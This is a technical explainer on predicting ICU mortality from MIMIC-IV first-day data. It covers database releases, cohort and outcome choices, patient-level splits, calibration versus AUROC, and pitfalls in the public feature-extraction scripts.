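# Predicting ICU Mortality from MIMIC-IV: First-Day Data, Cohort Choices, Fairness and Reliability

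## What MIMIC-IV holds and what a first-day mortality model predicts

In *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied 64,015 intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital. Patients with no known race made up 14.3% of the total but about 28% of the deaths, so a researcher who drops them loses more than a quarter of the deaths that a mortality model can learn from.

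MIMIC-IV, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, is a database of de-identified patient records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The hospital builds it with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and approved researchers can use it free of charge. Because the records come from a single hospital, all research on them reflects that hospital's patients and practices. Predicting death in the intensive care unit (ICU) is one of the database's most common uses. Ho, Ben Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Research Topics and Trends in MIMIC‐IV*, collected 1,150 research articles from 2021 to 2024 on the database and found the word "mortality" in 46% of the titles.

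### The records and the people in them

*MIMIC-IV* version 3.1 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) covers 364,627 adults who came to the hospital's emergency department or one of its ICUs between 2008 and 2022. Of these, 141,175 only ever visited the emergency department. The data relevant to ICU mortality cover 94,458 ICU stays by 65,366 people.

The database groups its tables by which of the hospital's two record systems they come from. The hosp tables come from the hospital-wide electronic record and hold admissions, laboratory results, prescriptions and billing codes for diagnoses. The icu tables come from the bedside system in which ICU staff chart heart rate, blood pressure, infusions and urine output. Three identifiers connect the tables: subject_id for the person, hadm_id for the hospital admission and stay_id for one unbroken period in an ICU. A person can have several admissions,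 and an admission can include several ICU stays.

Bedside rows include the ICU stay identifier, so a stay's heart rates are simple to look up. Laboratory rows include the patient identifier and usually the admission identifier, but not the stay identifier, so the programmer has to compare the time of each blood test with the time the ICU stay began. Joining on the admission alone will pull in tests from the ward before the stay or from after its first day, and the model will no longer use only first-day data.

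Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, describe how they removed the 18 kinds of identifier that US privacy law names. They replaced the hospital's patient and admission numbers with random ones, and shifted all of each patient's dates by the same random number of days, into a period between 2100 and 2200. Two blood tests taken four hours apart therefore remain four hours apart, and "the first 24 hours" keeps its meaning. But dates can't be compared between patients, since two people admitted in "2130" may really have arrived a decade apart. The only indication of the real date is a three-year band, such as 2011 to 2013, tied to one reference year for each patient.

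Patients over 89 in their reference year are all recorded as 91, so a model cannot distinguish a patient of 90 from one of 100. MIMIC-IV also omits dates of death more than a year after a patient's last hospital discharge. This doesn't affect models that predict death in hospital, but it prevents studies of survival beyond that year.

Users need approval to download MIMIC-IV, even though it is described as "freely accessible". According to *What is credentialing?*, a help page on PhysioNet, the site that distributes the files, applicants must pass an identity check, submit a report of their training in human subjects research and sign a data use agreement. Every member of a team and every student in a class needs individual approval. PhysioNet (2026) warned in June of delays in reviewing applications. Under a US Justice Department rule, PhysioNet's *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security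 Program* also bars users in or tied to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries from certain controlled datasets.

The agreement also forbids sharing records with third parties, and PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) applies this rule to online chatbots and APIs. It strongly recommends running language models on the researcher's own machines.

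### The prediction task

A mortality model takes a list of numbers about a patient, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and estimates the probability that the patient will die. The numbers, called features, come from an observation window, here roughly the first 24 hours in the ICU. The outcome Y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, and the model's estimate f(x) is meant to approximate P(Y = 1 | x), the probability of death given those features. Acting on the estimate also requires a threshold t, and the model flags the patient when f(x) is at least t.

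*Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients* (Karim, Kim and Jeong, 2026) follows this pattern closely. It summarises six vital signs (heart rate, respiratory rate, three blood pressure measures and temperature) over the first day, using six values for each: mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum, first value and last value. It also uses age, sex and the ratio of heart rate to systolic pressure. It predicts death later in the same hospitalisation.

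A minimum over the first 24 hours can be computed only once those hours have passed, so the model can give its estimate only then, and only for patients still in the ICU. That condition cut the cohort from 65,283 patients to 51,598. The model therefore estimates the probability of death given x and given that the patient was alive and in the ICU at hour 24, which differs from a newly admitted patient's risk.

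A mortality model can easily end up using information recorded after the time of prediction. *ICU mortality prediction via multimodal learning on MIMIC-IV clinical data* (Falcone, Forestiero and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.940 on the usual ranking measure, where 1 is perfect, for a model that uses discharge summaries. Doctors write those at the end of a hospital stay, and the summary for a patient who died there may well record the death. The score therefore measures how well the model sorts completed stays and can't be compared with that of a forecast made on day one.

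To compare ICUs, analysts add up the predicted risks of each unit's patients and check the total against the number of deaths, because raw death rates make units that take the sickest patients look worse. Researchers who compare treatments use predicted risk to adjust for one group having been sicker at the start. A hospital might also want the model to warn staff about particular patients, and only this use needs a threshold, to set how high the predicted risk must be to trigger a warning.

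### Ranking and risk, on ten invented patients

These uses ask for different virtues in a model. Suppose two models score the same ten patients, three of whom die.

| Patient | Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | died | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | survived | 60% | 27% |
| 3 | died | 45% | 17% |
| 4 | survived | 35% | 12% |
| 5 | survived | 25% | 8% |
| 6 | died | 20% | 6% |
| 7 | survived | 15% | 4% |
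| 8 | survived | 10% | 3% |
| 9 | survived | 6% | 2% |
| 10 | survived | 4% | 1% |

The standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The three patients who died and the seven survivors form 21 pairs. Patient 1 ranks above all seven survivors, patient 3 above six and patient 6 above four, so 17 pairs are ranked correctly and the AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81. Both models have this AUROC because they rank the patients in the same order.

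Their risks are another matter. Model A's percentages add up to 3.0 expected deaths, exactly what happened, while Model B's add up to 1.3. Agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency is called calibration, and analysts usually measure it by fitting the line

logit P(Y = 1) = a + b · logit f(x), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is fixed at 1. Ideally it is 0, and a positive value means the model predicted too little risk. Model A's intercept is 0. Model B's is about 1.4, so the true odds of death were about four times the predicted odds (e^1.4 ≈ 4).

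The calibration slope is the value of b when the line is fitted freely, and its ideal is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. If a third model doubled all of Model A's logits, a risk of 80% would become 94% and one of 20% would become 6%. The order of the patients would stay the same, but the slope would halve. (Nobody should estimate a slope from three real deaths; the table is only there for the arithmetic.)

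Some papers instead report the intercept a from the free fit, where the slope is also estimated, and the two intercepts can differ greatly. *Perioperative nutrition-related laboratory profiles predict outcomes after digestive procedures* reports both for a model of death within a year, tested on surgical cancer patients in MIMIC-IV. The freely fitted intercept was 0.228, which looks small. With the slope held at 1, it was 1.398, and 1.79 times as many patients died as the model predicted. Refitting the probabilities reduced their error and left the ranking of patients roughly unchanged.

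At a given threshold, sensitivity is the share of patients who died whom the model flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of survivors whom it flagged. With a threshold of 20%, Model A flags patients 1 to 6, who include all three patients who died (a sensitivity of 100%) and three of the seven survivors (a false-positive rate of 43%). Model B flags only patients 1 and 2, one of whom died, so its sensitivity is 33% and its false-positive rate is 14%. A ward that switched from A to B because their AUROCs were equal would miss two of the three deaths unless it also lowered the threshold.

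### From severity scores to language models

Doctors used points systems called severity scores for this task long before machine learning reached the ICU. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), in use since 1996, gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, usually from the worst values of the first day, and adds them up to a maximum of 24. SOFA ranks patients by severity but does not give a probability of death. The Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS II) does. As Falcone and colleagues describe, it sums weighted points for 17 variables into a score S and converts that into a risk p with the formula logit(p) = α₀ + α₁S + α₂ ln(S + 1), where the α terms are fixed constants.

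Ellen and colleagues found that the first-day value of the revised SOFA, which appeared in October 2025, predicted death in the ICU with an AUROC of 0.77 in MIMIC-IV. They also report an overall calibration intercept of 0 and slope of 1, but they note that these values are forced because they obtained the probabilities by fitting a curve to the same patients. The two values are therefore not evidence in the score's favour.

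Logistic regression also uses a weighted sum, but learns the weights from the data at hand: logit f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ. As a feature increases, the predicted risk can only rise or only fall, unless the analyst adds extra terms. Boosted trees don't have this restriction, so a very low and a very high temperature can both raise the predicted risk. The method builds hundreds of small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. On the vital-sign data of Karim and colleagues, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.728 and XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, reached 0.803.

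The logistic regression in the same experiment is a real example of Model B, though its error is in the other direction. The team trained it with weights that made the rare deaths count as much in total as the survivals, a common method that tends to inflate predicted risk. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, was 0.211. Giving every patient the average risk of 10.35% would have scored 0.093. The regression ranked patients far better than chance, but its probabilities were less accurate than that constant guess. XGBoost, trained without such weights, scored 0.080.

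XGBoost's own figures show how much hangs on the threshold:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 43.4% | 10.1% |
| 10% | 72.8% | 27.3% |

At the usual 50% threshold, the model predicted 97 of 1,068 deaths. This low share doesn't necessarily mean the model is poor, because when about one patient in ten dies, few have a first-day risk above 50%, and even well-calibrated probabilities will seldom exceed it.

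Neural networks learn their own combinations of the inputs. One type, the transformer, is also the basis of today's language models and can process a patient's record as a sequence of events. *Feature-token clinical transformer for 24-h landmark mortality risk stratification* applies a transformer at the 24-hour mark to 11,156 MIMIC-IV patients with heart failure, 13.3% of whom died in hospital. The newest approach is to write the record out in words and give it to a language model.

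*Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (Gupta, Delaney and Russo, 2026) compared several of these forms on MIMIC-IV version 3.1. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.817, and a transformer trained on medical codes had 0.866. Mistral-7B, a general language model, had 0.559 when prompted for a prediction without further training, and 0.887 after further training on patient records and on the task. When the researchers replaced the written descriptions with bare codes and repeated the training, the same model's AUROC fell to 0.772, which suggests that much of its performance depended on the meaning of the words.

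XGBoost received only counts of how often each code occurred, and no measured values, so the gap between it and the language model probably overstates what a language model would add to good first-day features. At the moment of ICU admission, Gupta and colleagues predicted whether a patient would die in the ICU, so their 0.817 is not directly comparable with the 0.803 of Karim and colleagues.

A language model can also rank patients well by risk but predict too many deaths. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the discharge summaries of MIMIC-IV cancer patients and predict death within 90 days. Its average AUROC across 11 cancers was 0.858. With a 50% threshold, however, it predicted death for 36% of patients, when only 16% died. Its accuracy was 75.1%, lower than the 83.6% achieved by predicting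 that everyone survives. Choosing a threshold for each cancer from a separate set of patients raised accuracy to 86.5% without changing the model.

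## Choosing the database release, the ICU stays and the outcome

Anyone building a mortality model on MIMIC-IV must first choose which release of the database to use, which ICU stays to include and which deaths to count. Two teams that choose differently can report different death rates from the same hospital, even with the same algorithm.

### The release

The number of ICU stays in MIMIC-IV has gone down as well as up. The release notes by Johnson and colleagues give this history:

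| Version | Date | ICU stays | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | June 2022 | 76,943 | Adds state death records, drops newborns |
| 2.1 | November 2022 | 73,181 | Withholds 3,762 stays as a test set |
| 2.2 | January 2023 | 73,181 | Withholds a different set of patients |
| 3.0 | July 2024 | 94,458 | Adds 2020 to 2022, alters some laboratory codes by mistake |
| 3.1 | October 2024 | 94,458 | Restores the laboratory codes |

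In version 2.1 the developers removed 15,748 people from the public files to keep as an internal test set. Version 2.2 has the same number of ICU stays, 73,181, but the developers changed which people they withheld, so studies using the two versions can have somewhat different patients. Version 3.0 has 29% more stays and adds the years of the Covid-19 pandemic, so its mix of illnesses probably differs from that in earlier releases. The notes for version 3.1 give the same count as those for 3.0, but the developers modified the table of ICU stays, so it is worth counting the rows after download.

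These counts can also identify which release a paper used when it doesn't name one. *In-Hospital Mortality Prediction among Intensive Care Unit Patients with Acute Ischemic Stroke* describes MIMIC-IV as covering 431,231 hospitalisations of 299,712 patients, which fits only versions 2.1 and 2.2. It also wrongly describes all of these people as ICU patients. Johnson and colleagues report in their paper on the database that only 50,920 people in version 2.2 had been in an ICU.

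In version 3.0, the numeric codes (itemids) of some laboratory tests changed unintentionally. The mistake is easy to miss because the table of results holds only the codes, and a separate MIMIC table, *d_labitems*, links each code to the name of its test. In version 3.1, the developers restored the codes and checked them against version 2.2.

Suppose a script collects troponin T, a marker of heart damage, by asking for every row with the code 51003. If the test has moved to another code, the database finds no matching rows and returns an empty result, which is a valid answer to the query and produces no error message. The script then treats troponin as missing for every patient, a later step fills the gaps with a typical value, and the model trains as usual on a column that contains no information. If the old code now belongs to some other test, the column fills up with that test's values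 instead. (Troponin T is only an illustration, since the release notes don't list the affected tests.)

A script can guard against this by looking up the name behind each code and stopping if it isn't the expected one. It also helps to compare each test's median result, and the share of stays with at least one result, with those from another release. Codes have changed at other times too. Version 2.0 changed 43 of them, all for tests with fewer than 100 results, and in *Lab Event Mapping from Local Itemid to LOINC* a researcher found that several codes differed between versions 0.4 and 1.0.

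Version 3.1 was still the newest release in November 2026, when the front page of PhysioNet (2026) gave its publication date as 11 October 2024. The change log on the MIMIC website is outdated, since it stops at version 2.2 and lists that as the latest. Another MIMIC page still describes the data as ending in 2019 and lacking deaths outside the hospital.

Researchers who query the data on BigQuery, Google's cloud database, can change release without noticing, because the dataset names mimiciv_hosp and mimiciv_icu do not include a version. These datasets contained version 2.2 until late 2024, and PhysioNet's *2024 News* (2024) announced that version 3.1 would replace it on 25 November. The same script could therefore return 29% more stays after the change.

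The ready-made summary tables in mimiciv_derived moved to version 3.1 only on 22 April 2025, according to *v3.0.0* (2025), a release note for the public repository of MIMIC scripts. Before then, a query that combined stays from 3.1 with summaries from 2.2 would have dropped the new patients or left their values blank. Dataset names that include the version, such as mimiciv_v3_1_icu, prevent this. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2025) explain in *MIT-LCP/mimic-code* that the summary tables now also come with a small _metadata table, which gives the MIMIC-IV version they were built from.

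A new model should use version 3.1, and there is no good reason to start a project on version 3.0. A replication should use the release the original study used, and the repository's maintainers keep a copy of the version 2.2 summary tables for this purpose.

### First stay or all stays

Keeping one stay for each of the 65,366 people drops 29,092 of the 94,458 ICU stays, or 31%.

Many patients have several ICU stays, partly because the developers count a return from an ordinary ward as a new stay. A change of bed within the ICU doesn't count as one. Johnson and colleagues show the record of a patient who came to the ICU after a cardiac arrest, moved to a ward, had an operation and then went back to the ICU as planned, which makes two stays. The developers found no reliable way to tell planned returns from emergency ones, so they left all such stays separate for researchers to handle.

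"First stay" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the first ICU stay of each person or of each hospitalisation. The stroke study kept the first ICU stay of each hospitalisation, so someone hospitalised for two strokes a year apart could appear twice among its 3,489 hospitalisations.

The choice of stays interacts with the choice of outcome. Take an invented patient who enters the ICU on 1 March, moves to a ward, returns to the ICU on 7 March and goes home on 15 March. The following January she enters the ICU again on the 10th, moves to a ward on the 14th and dies there on the 16th. Counting from each ICU admission, her three stays get these labels:

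| ICU admission | Died in the ICU | Died in hospital | Died within 30 days | Died within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | no | no | no | yes |
| 7 March | no | no | no | yes |
| 10 January | no | yes | yes | yes |

A study of in-hospital death that keeps only her first stay counts her as a survivor, but a study of one-year death that keeps all her stays counts her death three times. A study of in-hospital death can also count one death more than once, because the database attaches that label to the whole hospitalisation. If she had died on the ward on 12 March, both of her March stays would count as deaths.

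The reasons to keep only each patient's first stay are mainly statistical. Each person counts once, so ordinary confidence intervals are valid and no death appears twice. Keeping all stays is closer to how a model would be used, since in a real ICU it would have to score everyone admitted, including returning patients.

The first-stay rule keeps every patient but only their earliest recorded ICU stay, so it removes the most stays from patients who return most often. The cohort will therefore contain too few stays by people who have long-term illnesses such as heart failure or cancer, need a series of operations, or got worse again after leaving the ICU. It will also miss some of their deaths, because a patient who survives the first hospitalisation and dies in the third counts as a survivor in a study of in-hospital death. The size of these effects has to be measured in each cohort by comparing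 the ages, diagnoses and death rates of the kept and dropped stays. Even the first stay in the database may not be the patient's first, since the records begin in 2008 and come from one hospital.

Including all stays is better for a model meant to score every ICU admission. The analyst should then compute confidence intervals by resampling people instead of stays, and can include the number of earlier ICU stays as a feature, since staff would know it at the time of prediction. One stay per person suits a study that only describes patients or checks a severity score. Picking that stay at random keeps some later stays in the cohort.

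### Keeping each patient on one side of the split

Analysts train a model on one set of patients and test it on another. If the cohort includes several stays per person, all of a person's stays have to go into the same set.

Suppose an analyst instead assigns each stay at random, with 80% going to training and 20% to testing. For a test stay by someone with two stays, the chance that the other stay is in the training set is 80%. For someone with k stays, the chance that at least one of the others is there is

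1 − 0.2^(k − 1),

which is 96% for three stays.

The model can then score well by recognising patients from the training data. Sex, height and long-standing blood abnormalities hardly change between stays, and two stays in one hospitalisation always share the same in-hospital outcome. A flexible model such as boosted trees can learn to associate a certain combination of values with death and predict death for that combination in the test set. This is a form of leakage, and it will make the AUROC higher than the model would achieve on new patients.

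To keep all of a patient's stays in the same set, the analyst splits the subject_id values first and then assigns each stay to its patient's set. The same applies to cross-validation, where each part of the data is used in turn for testing and the rest for training, and to any separate set for choosing a threshold. One line of code can check that no subject_id occurs in two sets.

That check doesn't work between MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. Both databases cover 2008 to 2012, but the developers gave patients new identifiers in MIMIC-IV, so researchers cannot match them. Johnson and colleagues therefore published the CareVue subset of MIMIC-III, which contains only patients who are not in MIMIC-IV. A team that trains on MIMIC-IV and tests on the rest of MIMIC-III may be testing on some of its training patients.

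### Which deaths to count

Karim and colleagues predicted death in hospital, Gupta and colleagues predicted death in the ICU, and Zhan and colleagues predicted death within 90 days. MIMIC-IV does not record these three outcomes equally well.

**Death in the ICU** is the outcome closest to the care that the first day's measurements describe. To identify it, an analyst compares the time of death with the time the ICU stay ended, but the two don't always agree. In *Precise time of in_hospital_mortality*, a discussion on the MIMIC code repository, pszolovits counted 5,319 patients who died during an ICU stay and 1,639 who died in the hospital but outside the ICU. Together, these fall well short of the 8,598 hospital deaths with a recorded time, and the post doesn't explain the difference. For a few patients, the ICU stay ended as much as 140 hours after death, so the recorded end of a stay is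 evidently an administrative time and is sometimes late.

The opposite case is a death shortly after the recorded end of the stay, and counting it as an ICU death requires a time margin. *Electronic Health Records* (Alkan, Huijsdens and colleagues, 2025), which uses MIMIC-III, counts deaths up to six hours after the patient left the ICU. The software pipeline reprodicu allows eight hours, on the reasoning that such a death falls within the same shift. A death seven hours after leaving therefore counts as an ICU death only under the reprodicu rule. ICU mortality also depends on where a hospital cares for dying patients, because a patient who moves to a ward for the last days of life counts as an ICU survivor.

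**Death in hospital** is the simplest outcome to extract. The field hospital_expire_flag is 1 if the patient died during the hospitalisation and 0 otherwise. It gave a death rate of 11.6% of ICU stays in version 2.2, according to Johnson and colleagues. The flag has small flaws. For example, pszolovits found 11 flagged deaths with no time of death. According to the MIMIC documentation, the hospital also sometimes opens a new account for an organ donor who has already died. This account looks like another hospitalisation, with a very short or even negative length and often the same time of death, so a careless count includes the death twice.

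Discharge to a hospice is a bigger problem. The discharge field separates HOSPICE from DIED, and a patient who leaves for a hospice has a death flag of 0 even if they die two days later. The model is then trained on labels that count some of the sickest patients as survivors. A hospital that sends more people to hospices will also have a lower in-hospital death rate, even if no more of its patients survive. Alkan and colleagues describe the same bias where hospitals routinely send severely ill patients home for care.

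Counting all deaths within a fixed follow-up period, wherever they happen, avoids having to decide how to classify patients discharged to hospice. Counting every hospice discharge as a death would be wrong for some patients, who live for months. Excluding hospice patients is worse, because it removes very sick people from the cohort based on information nobody had on the first day.

Measuring **death within 30 days** requires records from outside the hospital, which version 1.0 lacked. For version 2.0, the developers matched patients to the Massachusetts registry of deaths by name, date of birth and social security number. This raised the number of ICU patients with a recorded date of death from 8,223 to 23,844, so about two thirds of these deaths had been missing. In *Low 1-Year Mortality*, georgeasrian noticed a suspiciously low death rate in the year after a hip fracture, and another user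 suggested version 1.0 as the likely cause.

The matching misses some deaths. A patient who went home to another state and died there will probably have no date of death, which looks the same as survival. The combined field also has the date of death but not the time, so the 30 days have to be calendar days.

In-hospital death and 30-day death each include deaths that the other excludes. A patient who dies in hospital on day 45 counts only as an in-hospital death, while one who dies in a hospice on day 12 counts only as a 30-day death.

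**One-year mortality** includes many deaths that have less to do with the first day in the ICU. In *Interpretable machine learning for prognostic prediction in critically ill patients*, 13.0% of 15,930 MIMIC-IV patients with coronary artery disease died within 28 days of ICU admission and 25.5% within 365 days, so almost half of the year's deaths came after day 28. Alkan and colleagues argue that death within 30 days reflects the acute problem that brought the patient in, while death within a year is more influenced by chronic illness.

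One year is also the longest period the database supports, since the developers delete dates of death more than a year after the patient's last discharge. Every death within a year of an ICU admission also falls within a year of that discharge, so the deletion doesn't remove any one-year deaths. The developers collected the death records two years after the last discharge in the database, so late reporting should cause few gaps.

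A recorded date of death doesn't mean that the patient died within a year of every ICU stay. A patient with ICU stays in 2150 and 2155 who died in 2155 has a date of death, but survived more than a year after the first stay. A script that treats any recorded date as a one-year death will mislabel that first stay. In studies of survival time, patients who keep returning to the hospital have longer follow-up than those who don't, so the analyst should end everyone's follow-up one year after the stay being studied.

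Small differences in code can change the number of deaths counted. Johnson and colleagues report 28,274 one-year deaths (38.6%) among the ICU stays in version 2.2. In the post *Replicating the Demographics Table in the MIMIC-IV Paper*, Incantatoric adapted the project's own notebook to recompute the figure and got 11,858. Nobody replied to the post, so the cause of the gap remains unknown.

For a first-day model, 30-day death is usually the best main outcome. It is close enough in time for first-day measurements to matter, and it doesn't depend on where the hospital sends its dying patients. In-hospital death is also worth reporting, for comparison with studies that used it.

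### Placing stays in calendar time

A hospital would use the model on future patients, so a test on later years is more realistic than a random split. Although the dates in MIMIC-IV are shifted, the developers release a three-year label for each patient (2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016, 2017–2019 or 2020–2022) for this kind of study.

The label applies only to the patient's reference year. If it runs from L to U, the reference year is a, and a stay began in the shifted year y, then the real year of the stay lies between

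L + (y − a) and U + (y − a).

In the MIMIC documentation's example, the reference year is 2153 and the label is 2008–2010. An admission in 2154 therefore took place sometime between 2009 and 2011, and one in 2155 sometime between 2010 and 2012.

An analyst might want to train on stays before 2020 and test on the rest. For a patient with the label 2017–2019, a stay in the reference year belongs in the training set, and a stay three years later belongs in the test set because it took place in 2020–2022. Stays one or two years after the reference year could fall before or after the start of 2020, so it is safest to leave them out. Applying the label to all of a patient's stays is simpler, but it would put the 2020–2022 stay in the training set.

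A person can also have stays on both sides of the cut. To keep the sets separate, the analyst removes from the test set anyone who appears in the training set, which again leaves it with fewer returning patients. The paper should report the number removed alongside any results by calendar period.

| Decision | What speaks for it | Sign that it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3.1 for a new model | Newest patients, correct laboratory codes | The stay count is far from 94,458, or a common blood test is missing for almost everyone |
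| The original release for a replication | Same starting population | The first count in the flow chart doesn't match |
| All ICU stays | Matches use at every admission | There are more deaths than people who died |
| First stay per person | Each person counts once | Some people still have two rows, because the code took the first stay per hospitalisation |
| Split by patient | Tests the model on people it has never seen | A subject_id occurs in both sets |
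| Death in the ICU | Closest to ICU care | The count changes noticeably when the margin goes from six to eight hours |
| Death in hospital | One ready-made field | Many "survivors" left for a hospice |
| Death within 30 days | Counts deaths wherever they happen | Almost all the deaths are in-hospital deaths, as in version 1.0 |
| Death within a year | Includes the effects of chronic illness | Some "one-year deaths" came years after the stay |
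| Split by calendar time | Closest to future use | All of a patient's stays have the same period, even those years apart |

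## Turning first-day vital signs and laboratory tests into features

After choosing the stays and the outcome, an analyst has to turn thousands of timestamped measurements per patient into one row of numbers. Few teams write all of the code for this themselves. The public MIMIC code repository has SQL scripts that do it, and the ready-made tables in mimiciv_derived contain their output. According to *MIMIC-IV Concepts*, the repository's guide to the scripts, the maintainers write them for BigQuery and convert them automatically for other databases, such as PostgreSQL and DuckDB.

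A paper that uses these tables depends on dozens of small decisions in the scripts. *m4 addMatView*, a file in an R package, contains a copy of the scripts from around the time of MIMIC-IV version 1.0. MIT-LCP's *Releases* lists several faults that the maintainers have corrected since then, so a result can depend on the release of the code as well as the release of the data.

### From item codes to clean values

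The first step is to select the right item codes. Heart rate is 220045. Systolic blood pressure has one code for readings from a catheter in an artery (220050) and another for readings from a cuff (220179). Codes from older projects often fail in MIMIC-IV. According to the MIMIC documentation, codes below 220000 belonged to a bedside system that the hospital no longer used in the years MIMIC-IV covers.

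The vital-sign script then merges codes for the same quantity. If a patient has an arterial and a cuff reading at the same minute, the script averages them, so readings of 70 and 90 become 80. The first-day minimum may then be 80, a pressure that neither device recorded. The copied script also selects codes 225309 (arterial systolic) and 225310 (arterial diastolic) but never puts their values into a column, although it does use the matching code for mean pressure. A patient whose nurses charted only under these three codes would have a mean pressure but no systolic or diastolic pressure.

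The script converts Fahrenheit temperatures to Celsius with (F − 32)/1.8. Staff sometimes enter the share of oxygen in the air a patient breathes as a fraction, such as 0.4, and sometimes as a percentage, such as 40, so the script multiplies values between 0.2 and 1 by 100. It discards values between 1 and 20, which are probably oxygen flows in litres typed into the wrong field.

Conversions can produce badly wrong values without an error message. Laboratories report some types of white blood cell as a percentage of all white cells, and the copied script calculates a missing absolute count by multiplying that percentage by the total without dividing by 100. A patient with a total of 10 (in thousands per microlitre) and 60% neutrophils gets a neutrophil count of 600 instead of 6. The line "Fixed imputation of cell counts" in the notes for version 2.2.0 of the code presumably refers to this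 fault.

Finally, the script blanks out impossible values. It keeps heart rates between 0 and 300, respiratory rates below 70, and Fahrenheit temperatures between 70 and 120. If a nurse types 37 °C into the Fahrenheit field, the script therefore records a missing value instead of a body temperature of 2.8 °C. The laboratory limits are much looser. Creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, is normally about 1 mg/dL, but the script accepts anything up to 150, so it doesn't catch a misplaced decimal point that turns 1.1 into 11.

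The lower limits can also discard real readings. They exclude a heart rate of 0, which usually means that a lead has come off but can also mean that the heart has stopped.

Blood test results appear in both the hospital-wide laboratory table and the ICU chart. In *lab data in hosp vs icu*, a discussion on the repository, a user quotes the documentation's advice to trust the laboratory table where the two disagree. A possible reason, according to the reply, is that the laboratory updates its record when a sample turns out to be invalid, while the ICU chart probably keeps the old number. The laboratory table also includes tests that never reach the ICU system.

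### What "first day" means in each script

The older scripts for MIMIC-III did not agree on when the first day starts. *vitals first day* begins at ICU admission, while *blood gas first day* reaches back six hours before it. In the copied MIMIC-IV scripts, both windows start six hours before admission, but other measurements still follow other rules:

| Measurement | Window starts | Window ends | Rows matched by | Values kept |
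|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | 6 hours before ICU admission | 24 hours after | ICU stay | Minimum, maximum, mean |
| Laboratory tests | 6 hours before | 24 hours after | Patient | Minimum, maximum |
| Blood gases | 6 hours before | 24 hours after | Patient | Minimum, maximum |
| Dialysis | 6 hours before | 24 hours after | ICU stay | Whether present, and type |
| Urine output | ICU admission | 24 hours after | ICU stay | Total |
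| Coma scale | No limit | No limit | ICU stay | Lowest score |

For most features, the "first 24 hours" window therefore covers 30 hours. The release notes up to version 2.4.0 list no change to these windows, except possibly to the one for the coma scale.

The extra six hours matter much more for blood tests than for vital signs. The vital-sign script uses only rows with the ICU stay's identifier, so it leaves out most readings from the emergency department or the ward. The laboratory script matches on the patient, so it includes tests on blood drawn anywhere in the hospital. Including earlier tests is sensible because a result from an hour before admission is still informative about the patient on arrival, and staff may see no need to repeat the test.

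Matching on the patient has side effects, though. If someone leaves the ICU and returns four hours later, tests from the end of the first stay count towards the second. Laboratory tests also continue to count after the patient leaves, so someone who moves to a ward at hour 10 has 10 hours of vital signs and 24 hours of blood tests.

The script also selects laboratory results by sample time, which is usually when staff drew the blood. A sample taken 23 hours and 40 minutes into the stay is included even if its result arrives an hour later, after the model has given its estimate. To prevent this leakage, the analyst can filter on *storetime*, the time the result entered the system. The derived chemistry table doesn't include that column, so the analyst needs to use the raw laboratory table.

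The copied "first-day" script has a far worse error in the Glasgow Coma Scale, which adds up points for eye opening, speech and movement, from 3 (deep coma) to 15 (fully alert). The script takes the lowest score from the entire ICU stay. A patient who arrives alert, falls into a coma on day 9 and dies on day 10 gets a first-day score of 3, so a model trained on that column will look better at predicting death than it is. Version 2.3.0 of the code fixed a bug in the first-day coma score, but the notes don't describe it, so anyone using an older table should check the script for a time limit.

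The same leak affects the script for APS III, the part of the APACHE III severity score that measures disturbed physiology, because it takes its coma points from the same table. Its oxygen and acid-base points use blood gases from the entire stay. It also checks for chronic kidney disease in the billing diagnoses, which coders assign after discharge. A study that reports a high AUROC for first-day APS III, or uses the score in a larger model, may be relying partly on data from the following week.

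### One patient, three windows

Suppose a patient enters the ICU at 14:00 on 3 May. By then, a nurse has charted one heart rate under the new stay, and the emergency department has sent one creatinine test.

| Time | Hours from admission | Heart rate | Creatinine (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May, 10:30 | −3.5 | | 2.4 |
| 3 May, 13:40 | −0.3 | 134 | |
| 3 May, 14:10 | 0.2 | 128 | |
| 3 May, 15:00 | 1 | | 1.9 |
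| 3 May, 18:00 | 4 | 112 | |
| 3 May, 23:00 | 9 | 96 | |
| 4 May, 05:00 | 15 | | 1.3 |
| 4 May, 06:00 | 16 | 88 | |
| 4 May, 13:30 | 23.5 | 84 | |
| 4 May, 17:00 | 27 | 131 | |

The MIMIC-IV scripts would turn this record into the first row below. The other rows show the results for a window that starts at admission and for one that starts at admission and ends 12 hours later.

| Window (hours) | Heart rate: min | max | mean | Creatinine: min | max |
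|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to 24 | 84 | 134 | 107 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 0 to 24 | 84 | 128 | 101.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0 to 12 | 96 | 128 | 112 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Starting the window at admission excludes the creatinine of 2.4, which showed how poorly the kidneys were working before treatment. Under APS III, this patient's creatinine scores 7 points with the first window and 4 with the second, assuming normal urine output. The heart rate scores 7 points with both.

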